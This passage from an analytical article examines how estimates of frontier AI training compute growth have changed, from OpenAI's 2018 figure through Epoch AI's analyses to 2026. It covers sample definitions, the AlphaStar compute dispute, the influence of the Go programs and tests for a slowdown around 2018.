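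Sevilla and colleagues marked the models that seemed to stand apart on the chart, then searched for a rule that would reproduce their choice. The rule uses a z-score, which is the logarithm of a model's training compute minus the average for models published at around the same time, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely those models are spread. From 2016 onwards, a model with a z-score above 0.76 counted as large-scale.

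That threshold is low. In a bell-shaped distribution, about 22% of values lie at least that far above the average, so the rule would label some models "large-scale" in almost any sample, whether or not the biggest ones were a separate kind of project. In the calculation covering 2016 to 2022, it selected 20 of 83 models, or 24%.

The case for two trends therefore rests on two other observations by Sevilla and colleagues. First, when they set the large models aside, the growth rate of the rest changed little, with compute doubling every 5.3 months up to 2016 and every 5.9 months afterwards. Second, they thought companies had begun to spend far more on a few flagship projects than earlier trends would have suggested. They cited AlphaGo Zero, GPT-3 and the StarCraft-playing program AlphaStar, which cost an estimated $12 million. But they wrote that it was hard to tell without inside knowledge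 whether these projects were a new category or a continuation of the old trend.

The boundary between the groups is uncertain. The paper lists 13 systems, including OpenAI Five and DALL-E, that could reasonably go in either group, which is a lot when the large-scale group has only 16 to 20. It also describes the gap between the groups as 10- to 100-fold in the abstract but 100- to 1,000-fold in the conclusion. The growth rates depend little on where the boundary lies. Lowering the threshold from 0.76 to 0.54 enlarges the large-scale group from 20 models to 32 but lengthens its doubling time only from 10.3 months to 11.6. The paper acknowledges that the slower growth of the large models could be noise.

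### How much of the fall comes from the sample?

OpenAI's trend line rises by 3.5 doublings a year. For the same years, Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 3.7 months, or 3.2 doublings a year. With data up to February 2022, the same kind of sample gives a doubling time of 5.7 months, or 2.1 doublings a year. The change of sample therefore explains about a fifth of the drop from 3.5 to 2.1, and the extra years explain about four-fifths.

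Growth after 2017 was faster than the 4.3-fold a year found for the whole period. When Sevilla and colleagues fitted the two periods separately, compute doubled every 3.7 months up to December 2017 and every 4.5 months after it, compared with every 5.7 months for the whole period. A single line through all the points is flatter than either separate line because the first ends at about 10^21 FLOP and the second starts at about 5 × 10^19, a twentieth of that.

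This could mean that a single trend slowed down, or that OpenAI had mixed the start of a separate large-scale trend with the ordinary one. Sevilla and colleagues preferred the second explanation, partly because Alex Lyzhov had argued in 2021 that OpenAI's single trend did not extend past 2017. Both explanations depend heavily on the few very large Go programs at the end of OpenAI's chart.

### The largest ten, or everything notable?

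By 2024 there were compute estimates for 333 notable models since 2010, up from 98. Across this whole group, Epoch AI found that training compute grew 4.1-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024 (90% interval 3.7 to 4.6), in line with the 4.4-fold it had found two years earlier, and concluded that the trend had held. The models released since February 2022 are weak evidence for that, because their growth rate of 4.4-fold has an interval from 1.5 to 11.8, which would fit almost any rate from Moore's law to OpenAI's 2018 figure.

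Sevilla and Roldán replaced the z-score with a simpler rule, which counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. Epoch AI's *Overview* of its database uses the same definition. Under this rule, frontier compute grew 5.3-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024 (4.9 to 5.7). The old z-score rule, applied to the same data for the same years, gives 3.7-fold (3.4 to 4.0), and the two intervals don't overlap.

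Epoch AI preferred the new rule because outliers and small models affect it less. A z-score depends on every other model of the same period. Adding a batch of small models to the database lowers the average, so some middling models may then count as large-scale, but it can't change the top ten.

The top-ten rule could also exaggerate the growth rate, because the database contains few early models. The list that Epoch AI published with a later estimate has only ten notable models for 2010 and 2011 combined, compared with more than 60 for 2023. A fairly ordinary model could therefore rank among the ten largest in 2011 but not in 2023. The effect is probably small, though. It should be larger for longer lists, but Sevilla and Roldán found similar rates, between 5.15-fold and 5.44-fold, for every list from the top five to the top twenty.

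The definition of "notable" has also changed. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, the guide to what goes into the database, a model now needs more than 5,000 citations to qualify that way, up from 1,000 in the earlier studies. A model can also qualify on training cost, with thresholds of $1 million or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far. A sample chosen partly for training cost is not neutral for measuring growth in training compute. Epoch AI's later estimate, based on 428 notable models up to September 2025, is 4.7-fold a year in its regression table and 4.4-fold in its headline, with no explanation of the difference. Some of the rise from 4.1-fold may come from the new criteria.

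The full-period figure for the top ten also averages over a slowdown. Epoch AI found that frontier growth slowed around 2018, to about 4.2-fold a year. Its separate analysis of the largest models since 2018 also found 4.2-fold annual growth (80% interval 3.7 to 4.6), and the result is much the same for the top 5, 10 or 15 models.

That analysis also splits the growth into its sources. The number of chips per training run rose 1.7-fold a year, training time 1.5-fold and the speed of each chip 1.4-fold. (These multiply to only about 3.6, because each calculation leaves out the models for which that detail is missing.) About a third of the growth therefore came from running the chips for longer, which OpenAI had not listed among the causes in 2018. This source will run out before the others, because at 1.5-fold a year a training run that now takes three months would take two years within five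 years.

### Why a group that is catching up grows faster

Compute grew faster than this for language models. Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year (7.4 to 12.2) between June 2017, when the transformer appeared, and May 2024, doubling every 3.7 months. Someone looking only at language models could conclude that OpenAI's trend had continued almost unchanged for another seven years.

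Sevilla and Roldán's explanation is that language models started far behind the frontier. In Epoch AI's later list, for example, OpenAI's GPT-1 used 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP in June 2018, while the largest model outside games at that time, the image-recognition network ResNeXt-101, used 8.7 × 10^21 FLOP, about 480 times as much. Two years later GPT-3 used 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP and was the largest model on the list. Training compute for OpenAI's language models had grown 17,000-fold, with a factor of 480 from catching up to the frontier and a factor of 36 from growth in the frontier itself.

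In general, if the frontier grows by a factor f each year, and a group that starts g times below it catches up in T years, then the group grows by

f × g^(1/T)

a year while it is catching up. For the GPT models, f is about 6, g is 480 and T is 2, which gives 6 × 22, or roughly 130-fold a year. But a gap can close only once. After that the group is the frontier, and the two rates have to be the same.

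The data fit this account fairly well. Growth in training compute among the ten largest language models at any time slowed around mid-2020, close to the release of GPT-3, though the slowdown could have come anywhere from April 2019 to December 2021. Epoch AI estimates that compute for these models has since grown 5.0-fold a year (3.1 to 7.3). Growth at the top of that interval would still be much faster than at the frontier as a whole, and Epoch AI called its conclusion tentative.

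Catching up may affect other populations too. In the 2022 study, language models doubled every 4.8 months and image models every 6.0, as one would expect if language had been further behind. (For games the estimate was 4.5 months, but the interval was so wide that it included no growth at all.)

Company figures may have the same problem. Epoch AI looked at the models that had ranked among each company's ten largest, and found growth of 5.3-fold a year for OpenAI, 4.9-fold for Google DeepMind and 7.1-fold for Meta. Meta may have grown faster because it started from a lower level, but the intervals are wide enough that all three could share the same rate. The estimate for OpenAI's main GPT models alone is 10.9-fold a year, but it is based on only five models and has an interval from 4 to 63. For forecasting the largest training run, the rate for the whole frontier is safer than the rate for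 whichever group has grown fastest.

### Could these rates have predicted GPT-4?

Sevilla and Roldán tested growth rates of fourfold and fivefold a year by checking whether they would have predicted GPT-4's training compute from GPT-3's. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP and came out in late May 2020, and GPT-4 followed 2.8 years later, in March 2023. Over that time, fourfold annual growth multiplies compute by 4^2.8, or about 48, and fivefold growth multiplies it by about 90. Epoch AI rounded the resulting predictions to 1 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and its estimate for GPT-4, 2 × 10^25, lies between them.

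Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, 3.5 years after GPT-3. For that date, the two trend lines give 4 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25 FLOP, and the model's estimated training compute is 5 × 10^25. GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra both fall between the two lines. The estimates imply that compute grew about 4.5-fold a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 4.2-fold a year from GPT-3 to Gemini Ultra.

The same calculation works for the other rates:

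| Growth per year from GPT-3 | Where the rate comes from | GPT-4, March 2023 (FLOP) | Gemini Ultra, December 2023 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3× | large-scale models, 2022 study | 3 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 |
| 3.2× | notable models before June 2020 | 8 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^25 |
| 4× | Epoch AI's range, lower end | 1 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 |
| 5× | Epoch AI's range, upper end | 3 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 |
| 6.9× | top ten before June 2020 | 7 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^26 |
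| 11.5× | OpenAI, 2018 | 3 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^27 |
| | Epoch AI's estimates for the models | 2 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 |

Projections from OpenAI's growth rate overestimate the training compute of GPT-4 about 14-fold and Gemini Ultra about 35-fold. Projections from the 2022 study's rate for large-scale models are too low by factors of about seven and nine, respectively. The study's doubt that the slow growth of the largest models was a real trend was justified.

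Sevilla and Roldán fitted the 4-5x range to data that included GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, so its success is less impressive than it looks. They therefore repeated the analysis with only the models released before GPT-3, and found that training compute had grown 3.2-fold a year (2.7 to 3.8) for notable models and 6.9-fold (5.9 to 8.0) for the top ten. A forecaster in 2020 would have had to choose between these rates or give a range for GPT-4 whose top was almost nine times its bottom. The true value is inside that range, and Epoch AI called the projection reasonably consistent with it. Someone with this data could at least have rejected a continued 11.5-fold trend before GPT-3 came out.

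Adding the years after GPT-3 brought the estimates closer together. It raised the annual growth rate for notable models from 3.2-fold to 4.1-fold and lowered the rate for the top ten from 6.9-fold to 5.3-fold. The agreement on four to five times a year is fairly recent, and in 2020 the estimate depended much more on which models were counted.

The targets are uncertain too. OpenAI never published GPT-4's training compute, and Epoch AI uses it as an example of a "Speculative" estimate, meaning one that could be wrong by a factor of 31 in either direction. Taken at face value, that range would allow growth of anywhere from 1.3-fold to 15-fold a year since GPT-3. The result also depends on the end point. PaLM, a language model that Google described in April 2022, used 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP according to Epoch AI, eight times as much as GPT-3 after less than two years. Running the test that month would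 have given about threefold growth a year. The retrodiction is good evidence against the extreme rates, particularly since Gemini Ultra supports the same conclusion as GPT-4, but it can't distinguish fourfold from fivefold growth.

### The estimates side by side

The bracketed ranges are 95% intervals for Sevilla and colleagues and 90% intervals for Epoch AI, except for the 80% interval in the analysis of chips and training time.

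| Study | Period | Models counted | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | 2012–2018 | 15 well-known systems with high compute | 11.5× | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | 1952–2010 | Milestone systems | 1.5× (1.3–1.6) | 21.3 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | 2010–2022 | Regular-scale | 4.3× (2.5–6.9) | 5.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | Late 2015–2022 | Large-scale | 2.3× (1.6–2.9) | 9.9 months |
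| Epoch AI, 2024 | 2010–May 2024 | Notable models | 4.1× (3.7–4.6) | 5.9 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 2010–May 2024 | Top ten at release | 5.3× (4.9–5.7) | 5.0 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | About 2018–May 2024 | Top ten, without two Go programs | 4.2× (3.6–4.9) | 5.8 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | June 2017–May 2024 | Notable language models | 9.5× (7.4–12.2) | 3.7 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Mid-2020–May 2024 | Top ten language models | 5.0× (3.1–7.3) | 5.2 months |
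| Epoch AI, 2024 | From 2012, 2015 or 2017 to May 2024 | Largest models of Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI | 4.9×, 7.1× and 5.3× | 5.2, 4.2 and 5.0 months |
| Epoch AI, chips and training time | Since 2018 | Largest models | 4.2× (3.7–4.6) | 5.8 months |
| Epoch AI, later estimate | 2010–September 2025 | Notable models | 4.7× (4.3–5.2) | 5.4 months |
| Epoch AI, November 2026 | Since 2020 | Top five language models | 5× | 5.2 months |

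## Did growth really slow around 2018, or did two Go programs distort the line?

In an April 2021 LessWrong post, *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, Alex Lyzhov argued that OpenAI's trend had ended at about the time OpenAI published it. The post updates OpenAI's chart with the largest newer experiments Lyzhov could find, including GPT-3, Google's chatbot Meena, and DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar. Compute for the largest run doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, but less than once between 2018 and 2021.

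The record for training compute rose by a factor of 1.96 in 31 months, from 1,860 petaflop/s-days for AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 to 3,640 for GPT-3 in May 2020. (Sevilla and colleagues, summarising Lyzhov, give a factor of 1.5, presumably from a higher estimate for AlphaGo Zero.) Lyzhov estimated that returning to the trend would take an experiment about 100 times the size of GPT-3, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

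A comparison of records uses very little data, though, so the slowdown might disappear if Lyzhov had underestimated or missed a single experiment. Some readers thought this had happened with AlphaStar.

### The dispute over AlphaStar

A commenter called Bucky pointed to an earlier calculation on the same forum that put AlphaStar at 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with Lyzhov's 2.0 × 10^23. On the higher estimate, AlphaStar came about 15 months after AlphaGo Zero and would have used 15 times as much compute. That is a doubling time of 3.8 months, which would leave OpenAI's trend more or less intact.

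The disagreement comes from one ambiguous sentence in DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the blog post that announced the program. The post describes a "league" of agents, or versions of the program, that learned by playing one another. DeepMind wrote that the league was "run for 14 days, using 16 TPUs for each agent", and a chart in the post numbers the agents up to 600. The earlier calculation counted 16 separate TPUs for each of the 600 agents, then halved the total because the league had started small and grown. It made no allowance for idle chips.

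Lyzhov thought this was a misreading, and a caption in the post supports that view. At each step DeepMind branched off new agents and froze the old ones, which stayed in the league as opponents but stopped learning. Most of the 600 were therefore not training at any given moment. If only one agent had been training at a time, the same sentence and Lyzhov's hardware assumptions would give about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, nearly 1,000 times less than the high estimate. DeepMind also mentioned a population of agents learning in parallel, so the true figure is somewhere in between, but the blog post doesn't include enough detail to calculate it.

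Lyzhov relied instead on the paper that DeepMind published in *Nature* in late 2019, which covers a later version of AlphaStar and is much clearer. DeepMind trained 12 agents, each on 32 TPUs for 44 days. Lyzhov's calculation was

12 agents × 44 days × 86,400 seconds × 32 TPUs × 420 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.33 ≈ 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP

This also contained a mistake. Robi Rahman of Epoch AI pointed out in a later comment that Lyzhov had confused TPU chips with TPU boards. The speed of 420 teraflop/s is for a board, which holds four chips, but DeepMind had counted chips. Rahman's corrected figure is 6 × 10^22 FLOP.

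| | Earlier forum calculation | Lyzhov | Rahman's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version of AlphaStar | January 2019 | Late 2019 | Late 2019 |
| Agents | 600 | 12 | 12 |
| Days | 14 | 44 | 44 |
| TPUs per agent | 16 | 32, treated as boards | 32, treated as chips |
| Total (FLOP) | 2.4 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^22 |
| Compared with AlphaGo Zero | 15× | 1.3× | 0.4× |

The estimates of AlphaStar's training compute differ by a factor of 40, so the choice between them determines whether the record kept to its old trend until 2019 or did not rise at all. The lowest, Rahman's, is the most credible. Epoch AI generally treats an estimate as accurate to within a factor of three when developers report the type of chip, the number of chips and the training time. Even at three times Rahman's figure, AlphaStar would have used 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, barely more than AlphaGo Zero. In *Tracking large-scale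 AI models*, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) listed every model they could find above 10^23 FLOP, and AlphaStar is not among them. The first two are AlphaGo Zero and its predecessor AlphaGo Master, both from 2017, and the next is Meena, from 2020.

Even if the highest estimate, 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, were correct, the slowdown would only have come later. The record would have jumped in January 2019 and then stood for more than three years, until PaLM, on published estimates, exceeded it in April 2022.

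### How far behind the trend was GPT-3?

Nine months after Lyzhov's post, Lohn and Musser wrote that the 3.4-month doubling had continued "more or less uninterrupted" from AlexNet to GPT-3. They agreed with Lyzhov about the size of GPT-3 and about OpenAI's growth rate, but they drew the trend line at a different height.

GPT-3's training compute was 5.5 times below Lohn and Musser's line, a delay of only about eight months. If the line starts from AlphaGo Zero instead, GPT-3 is more than two years behind. Compute that doubles every 3.4 months doubles 9.1 times in the 31 months between the two models, growing about 555-fold. That growth would take AlphaGo Zero's 1,860 petaflop/s-days to about 1.03 million, 280 times what GPT-3 used.

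| Trend line | October 2017 | May 2020 | GPT-3's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lohn and Musser's | about 36 | 20,000 | 5.5× |
| Starting from AlphaGo Zero | 1,860 | about 1,030,000 | 280× |

(The middle columns are in petaflop/s-days.) The two lines have the same slope, but one is about 50 times higher. AlphaGo Zero was that far above Lohn and Musser's line when it came out, and AlexNet was about 40 times above where the line would have been in 2012. One would expect such gaps with a line fitted to a mixed sample, because it also has to pass among the smaller systems. The gaps also make Lohn and Musser's remark easier to understand, since a model 5.5 times below a line doesn't look like the end of a trend when other points lie 40 or 50 times above it.

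However, a line meant to show whether the *largest* run kept growing at the old rate has to start from a run that was the largest of its time, and here Lohn and Musser's position is inconsistent with their own numbers. They say that GPT-3 used 600,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. That is 19.2 doublings in the 92 months from September 2012 to May 2020, or one every 4.8 months. At one every 3.4 months, there would have been 27 doublings, and compute would have grown about 140-million-fold. The 4.8-month average is also misleading because it combines two very different periods, with about 18 of the 19 doublings complete by October 2017.

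Lyzhov's "100 times GPT-3" falls between the two lines. In April 2021, a model needed about 40 times GPT-3's compute to reach Lohn and Musser's line and more than 2,000 times to reach the line from AlphaGo Zero. Everyone who looked at the largest runs could see a shortfall by then, but its size depended almost entirely on how much weight one gave AlphaGo Zero.

### Two points at the end of a line

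AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero used more than ten times as much compute as any model before them, according to Rahman and colleagues. They also came at the very end of the period that OpenAI studied, which matters as much as their size. The slope of a fitted line is

b = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²

where t is each model's date, y is the logarithm of its compute, and t̄ and ȳ are the averages. A model's influence on the slope is proportional to t − t̄, its distance in time from the middle of the sample. An unusually large model in the middle raises the whole line without tilting it. At the end it steepens the line, and at the beginning it flattens it.

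An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a developer releases a model every six months for five years, eleven in all, and training compute doubles with each release. If the last two models instead use 16 times as much compute as that trend implies, the fitted doubling time falls from 6 months to 4.5. If, in another five years of the same steady growth, the first two models are the ones 16 times above trend, the fitted doubling time rises to 8.9 months. Someone comparing the two periods would conclude that growth had slowed from 6.3-fold to 2.5-fold a year, when the underlying trend had been fourfold throughout.

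The two Go programs are at the end of OpenAI's period and near the beginning of any period that starts in 2017, so they exaggerate a slowdown by raising the earlier growth rate and lowering the later one. They hardly affect the rate over a longer period. When Epoch AI fitted a single line to the ten largest models from 2010 to May 2024, it found that compute grew 5.26-fold a year with the Go programs and 5.30-fold without them.

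Whether to leave out the two Go programs is debatable. Epoch AI called them "non-central examples of modern machine learning", because they learned by playing games and most of their compute went into simulating those games to generate data. That is a fair description, and for a while nobody trained another system like them at that scale. But OpenAI had listed this kind of self-generated data among the reasons that training runs were growing, and the programs did perform all those operations. It is also risky to decide which points are exceptions after seeing the chart. The safest course is to run every test with and without the Go programs.

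Growth slows even when the Go programs are excluded. The largest remaining system in OpenAI's worked calculations is Google's Neural Machine Translation system of September 2016, at 79 petaflop/s-days. Compute grew about 13,600-fold in the four years from AlexNet to that system, or 10.8-fold a year, but only 46-fold in the three years and eight months from there to GPT-3, or 2.8-fold a year. The translation estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of three, but growth still slows if the true figure was 25 petaflop/s-days, from 8.1-fold to 3.9-fold a year. GPT-3's small size doesn't fully explain the slowdown either, since growth from the translation system to GPT-4 was 3.4-fold a year.

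The growth of the largest runs seems to have slowed even without AlphaGo. But this comparison rests on a few hand-picked systems, and it provides little evidence of when the slowdown happened or whether it was gradual.

### One trend that slowed, or two trends?

A larger sample allows a better test. Sevilla and colleagues considered two readings, either that a single trend slowed or that OpenAI had mixed in a separate large-scale trend. These readings imply different things about the largest models. The table splits the Sevilla data at the end of 2017, when AlphaZero came out.

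| Models | Doubling time to December 2017 | Doubling time from then to February 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.7 months (2.8–6.2) | 4.5 months (3.3–7.1) |
| Regular-scale | 4.5 months (3.2–7.8) | 4.2 months (3.1–6.0) |
| Large-scale | 3.0 months (2.1–3.5), from September 2015 | 8.7 months (5.4–14.6) |

The ranges are 95% intervals. On the first reading, the change from 3.7 to 4.5 months is small compared with its uncertainty, so there may have been no slowdown. On the second reading, ordinary models kept growing at about the same rate as before, but growth among the largest models fell from 16-fold a year to 2.6-fold, and those two intervals don't overlap. The second reading explains why OpenAI's line was too steep for AI models in general, but not why the record stopped rising.

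The fast large-scale trend before 2018 is not much of a trend, though. It consists of seven systems from a little over two years, starting with AlphaGo Fan, the first version of AlphaGo, and ending with AlphaZero. It is to a large extent a record of how DeepMind's Go programs grew. (The printed starting value of 2 × 10^17 FLOP must be a mistake, because growth at the stated rate could not get from there to the end value of 3 × 10^23 in the time.)

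The higher spending that Sevilla and colleagues saw behind the large-scale trend did not last either. By the rough estimates they cite, AlphaGo Zero cost about $35 million, AlphaStar $12 million and GPT-3 $4.6 million. These figures look more like one company's exceptional spending on one project than the start of a lasting rise in budgets.

Another analysis in the same paper, which includes only models that set a new record for compute, suggests a third possibility. Record compute doubled every 7.2 months between 2009 and 2016. From 2016 to 2022, it doubled every 8.5 months with AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero included, and every 7.5 months without them. Removing the two programs increases the number of record-setters in the later period from seven to nine, because some later models that used less compute than they did then count as records. The line also fits the points much better, accounting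 for 93% of the variation instead of 66%.

A change from 7.2 to 7.5 months is not a slowdown. Sevilla and colleagues instead found a sudden jump around September 2015, with similar growth before and after. If that is right, OpenAI's line was steep because it included the jump, and the later lines were flatter because they started after it. The largest runs would have grown unusually fast only for a short time. But each period has only seven to nine models, and the researchers warn against relying on record-setting models because outliers dominate that group.

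### Testing for a break

By 2023 there were enough models to compare these possibilities more formally. The usual tool is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which scores how well a proposed shape fits the data and penalises it for being complicated:

BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L)

Here n is the number of models in the sample, k is the number of adjustable values in the shape, and L measures how probable the data would be if the shape were right. A lower score is better. The score includes a penalty for each adjustable value because a line with a bend can always fit at least as well as a straight one. With 100 models, the penalty is 4.6 points per value, so adding one, such as the date of the bend, lowers the score only if the better fit takes off more than 4.6 points.

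Lohn applied this test to Epoch AI's data in 2023, using only models with at least 10% as much compute as the previous record-holder. A line with a slowdown scored 32 points better than a straight one. Lohn treated a gap below 2 as insignificant and one between 5 and 10 as strong evidence. On a related score, the straight line had a one-in-fifty-million chance of being better.

These odds are probably too extreme. Epoch AI pointed out that Lohn's selection rule is sensitive to outliers, which could matter here. After AlphaGo Zero set its record, a new model needed at least 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP to be included. That removes smaller models from the years just after 2017, which raises the start of the later line and makes it flatter.

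Epoch AI repeated the test in 2024 with the ten largest models at any given time. It compared a straight line with a kinked line, which changes slope at some date, and a broken line, which can also jump at that date. It also tried ever-accelerating growth, which fitted far worse than the straight line. It used the date that gave the lowest BIC, with at least ten models on either side. Epoch AI then repeated the whole procedure on 1,000 random resamples of the data.

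| Shape | Go programs | BIC compared with a straight line | Recent growth per year | Date of the break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinked | included | 37.9 lower | 3.3× (2.8–4.1) | January 2018 (December 2016 to January 2018) |
| Broken | included | 44.2 lower | 4.35× (3.7–5.3) | June 2018 (December 2016 to April 2019) |
| Kinked | excluded | 20.9 lower | 4.2× (3.6–4.9) | January 2018 (October 2016 to August 2019) |
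| Broken | excluded | 19.2 lower | 4.8× (3.8–6.0) | August 2018 (September 2014 to June 2020) |

The kinked and broken lines both beat the straight line in 100% of the resamples, with or without the two Go programs. This is the best evidence that those programs did not create the break by themselves. Removing them roughly halves the kinked line's advantage, from 37.9 points to 20.9, which is still a very large gap.

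The date is much less certain. For its preferred fit, which excludes the Go programs, Epoch AI gives an interval of October 2016 to August 2019, but calls it an 80% interval in the text and a 90% interval in the table. "Around 2018" is therefore only a rough date. With the Go programs included, the interval for the kinked line narrows to December 2016 to January 2018. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero came out in January and October 2017, so the apparent precision probably comes from these two outliers.

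The estimate of recent growth depends less on the Go programs than Epoch AI's text suggests. The text contrasts 4.2-fold growth without them with 3.3-fold growth with them, using kinked lines for both. But when the Go programs are included, a broken line fits better, with a BIC about 6 points lower, and it gives 4.35-fold growth, close to the 4.2-fold growth from the best fit without them.

There is reason to be less confident than the BIC scores suggest, because the test can't clearly distinguish a bend from a jump. Without the Go programs, the kinked line is only 1.7 points better than the broken one, which is insignificant on Lohn's scale. The broken line's growth is 4.8-fold, but the interval includes 5.3-fold, the rate of the single straight line. The trend changed in those years, but its level may have changed more than its slope.

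Second, the bend barely improves predictions. Epoch AI checked this by fitting each shape to nine-tenths of the models and measuring how badly it missed the rest, repeating the process until every model had been left out once. Without the Go programs, the average squared error was 0.53 for the straight line, 0.51 for the kinked line and 0.54 for the broken one, so the slowdown at the frontier only just passes the check. Elsewhere in the same study, Epoch AI kept a straight line for Google DeepMind's largest models, even though BIC favored a break, because this check did not support one.

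The break also appears only among the largest models. For all notable models since 2010, a straight line has a slightly better BIC than any alternative, and the kinked line wins in only 42% of resamples. The result for the largest models doesn't depend on choosing exactly ten, since a broken line beats a straight one for every list from the top five to the top twenty.

The fall from OpenAI's 11.5-fold a year to about 4.2-fold since 2018 seems to come from both a better sample and slower growth. Training compute for the ten largest models grew 6.9-fold a year up to mid-2020. In doublings per year, OpenAI's figure is 3.5, the top-ten figure is 2.8 and the rate since 2018 is 2.1, so each cause accounts for about half of the drop. This split is very rough, because the 6.9-fold figure already includes two years of slower growth and the Go programs may also have raised it.

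### What could have slowed it down?

Epoch AI's suggested explanation is a "compute overhang" that lasted until about 2018. Early deep-learning experiments were small compared with the hardware already available. Once researchers saw that larger runs gave better results, they could expand quickly by using more of the existing GPUs. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, or 116 petaflop/s-days, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which took longer to get.

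This fits OpenAI's account that most runs in the early years used only a few GPUs. It also fits the largest models outside games from 2016 to 2018, which were trained with just under 10^22 FLOP. AlphaGo is harder to explain, because DeepMind used more than ten times that much compute in 2017. At least one company already had the hardware, so others may have been held back by cost or by the lack of a project that seemed worthwhile. Epoch AI said it did not have enough information to identify the cause and was not confident in its explanation.

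Sevilla and colleagues listed several other possible explanations, including the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, when GPUs in Germany and Austria sold for up to three times their recommended price. Lyzhov had also passed on a remark by the writer Gwern that disrupted supply and demand had partly caused the slowdown, which might be temporary. The shortage may have held back some runs, but it came too late to explain a break around 2018. Growth also did not return to its old rate after the shortage, at least in Epoch AI's data up to May 2024.

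Engineering and money are more plausible explanations. A run spread over thousands of chips needs specialist teams, and some mistakes can't be corrected once training is over. OpenAI found an error in how it had prepared GPT-3's training data but could not afford to train the model again. Sevilla and colleagues noted that OpenAI had received $500 million in computing credits from Microsoft. That would pay for training GPT-3 about 100 times. But if prices had stayed constant and training compute had grown 11.5-fold a year, a single run would have used up the whole sum within two years.

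The remaining possibility is that companies trained larger models without announcing them. This could hide moderate growth but is unlikely to hide a continuation of the old trend. A model on the line from AlphaGo Zero would have needed about a million petaflop/s-days by May 2020, which would have cost roughly $450 million at the low cloud prices that Lohn and Musser used.

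## How fast is frontier compute growing in 2026?

At the end of 2026, the usual estimate is that frontier training compute is growing fivefold a year. Epoch AI's dashboard of 5 November gives this rate for the five largest language models since 2020, with a doubling time of 5.2 months and a total increase of about 10,000-fold. A 2026 summary of Epoch AI's main findings gives a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. The evidence for this rate is good up to about the middle of 2025. Since then, the leading developers have published so little about their largest models that the real rate could be much lower. Outsiders can still track quantities such as chip sales and company budgets, which have mostly grown between 2.5-fold and fourfold a year.

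The 10,000-fold total is itself a hint that the data stop early. At fivefold a year, compute takes 5.7 years to grow that much, which leads from January 2020 to the autumn of 2025. A trend that had continued to November 2026 would have produced an increase of about 60,000-fold. (The total is a round number, so this is only a hint.)

### The last runs with an estimate

Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP runs to about mid-2025 and has 33 entries. Only 25 include a figure for training compute, and Epoch AI rates nine of those figures as high-precision. The eight without one include OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro and 2.5 Pro, which were among the most important models of their time.

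When a developer disclosed nothing, Epoch AI could often estimate a language model's training compute from its test scores. For each test, it fitted a curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute it knew, and then found the compute that matched the new model's score. When checked against models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, though the one for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high.

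This method fails for the newest models. Better algorithms give a new model a higher score for the same compute, which inflates the estimate. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, also get part of their score from compute they use after training. Epoch AI therefore did not apply the method to them. Direct evidence has also become scarcer. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose dataset sizes, parameter counts or training time for several of their most resource-intensive systems. The report adds that estimated training compute has continued to rise.

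No estimate in FLOP seems to be public for OpenAI's GPT-6, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 or xAI's Grok 5, and Epoch AI's list is too old to include Google's Gemini 4 or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. There are only rumours about Grok 5, including one repeated by R&D World that it would have six trillion parameters. That figure is not enough to calculate its training compute, because the calculation also needs the amount of training text, and Grok 5 is reportedly a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters on each piece of text.

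The largest run with a public estimate is therefore still Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI puts it at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 24 times as much as GPT-4, and calls it the largest known run to date. That statement may be a little out of date, because although Epoch's summary links to survey data from July 2026, it also names Amazon's New Carlisle site as the largest AI data centre, a position the site lost in May.

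The Grok 4 estimate is also uncertain. Epoch AI extrapolated from what it knew about Grok 3, relying on company statements it called "often vague" to assume how far xAI had scaled up. Its estimate was 246 million H100-hours. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip that the industry uses as a unit of computing capacity.) At the H100's top speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s, that much chip time would give 8.8 × 10^26 FLOP, so a total of 5 × 10^26 implies a utilisation of 57%. Epoch AI says the typical range for large runs is 30% to 50%. At 40%, Grok 4 would have used 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, less than the 4.6 × 10^26 that Epoch AI lists for Grok 3. Training at lower numerical precision, which makes the chips faster, could explain the higher utilisation, but the estimate is too uncertain to conclude much from the small step between the two models.

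On Epoch AI's figure, Grok 4 was roughly on trend. Training compute had grown 4.2-fold a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4. What happened next depends on models that nobody outside the companies can measure:

| Largest run by December 2026 | Growth per year since GPT-3 | Growth per year since GPT-4 |
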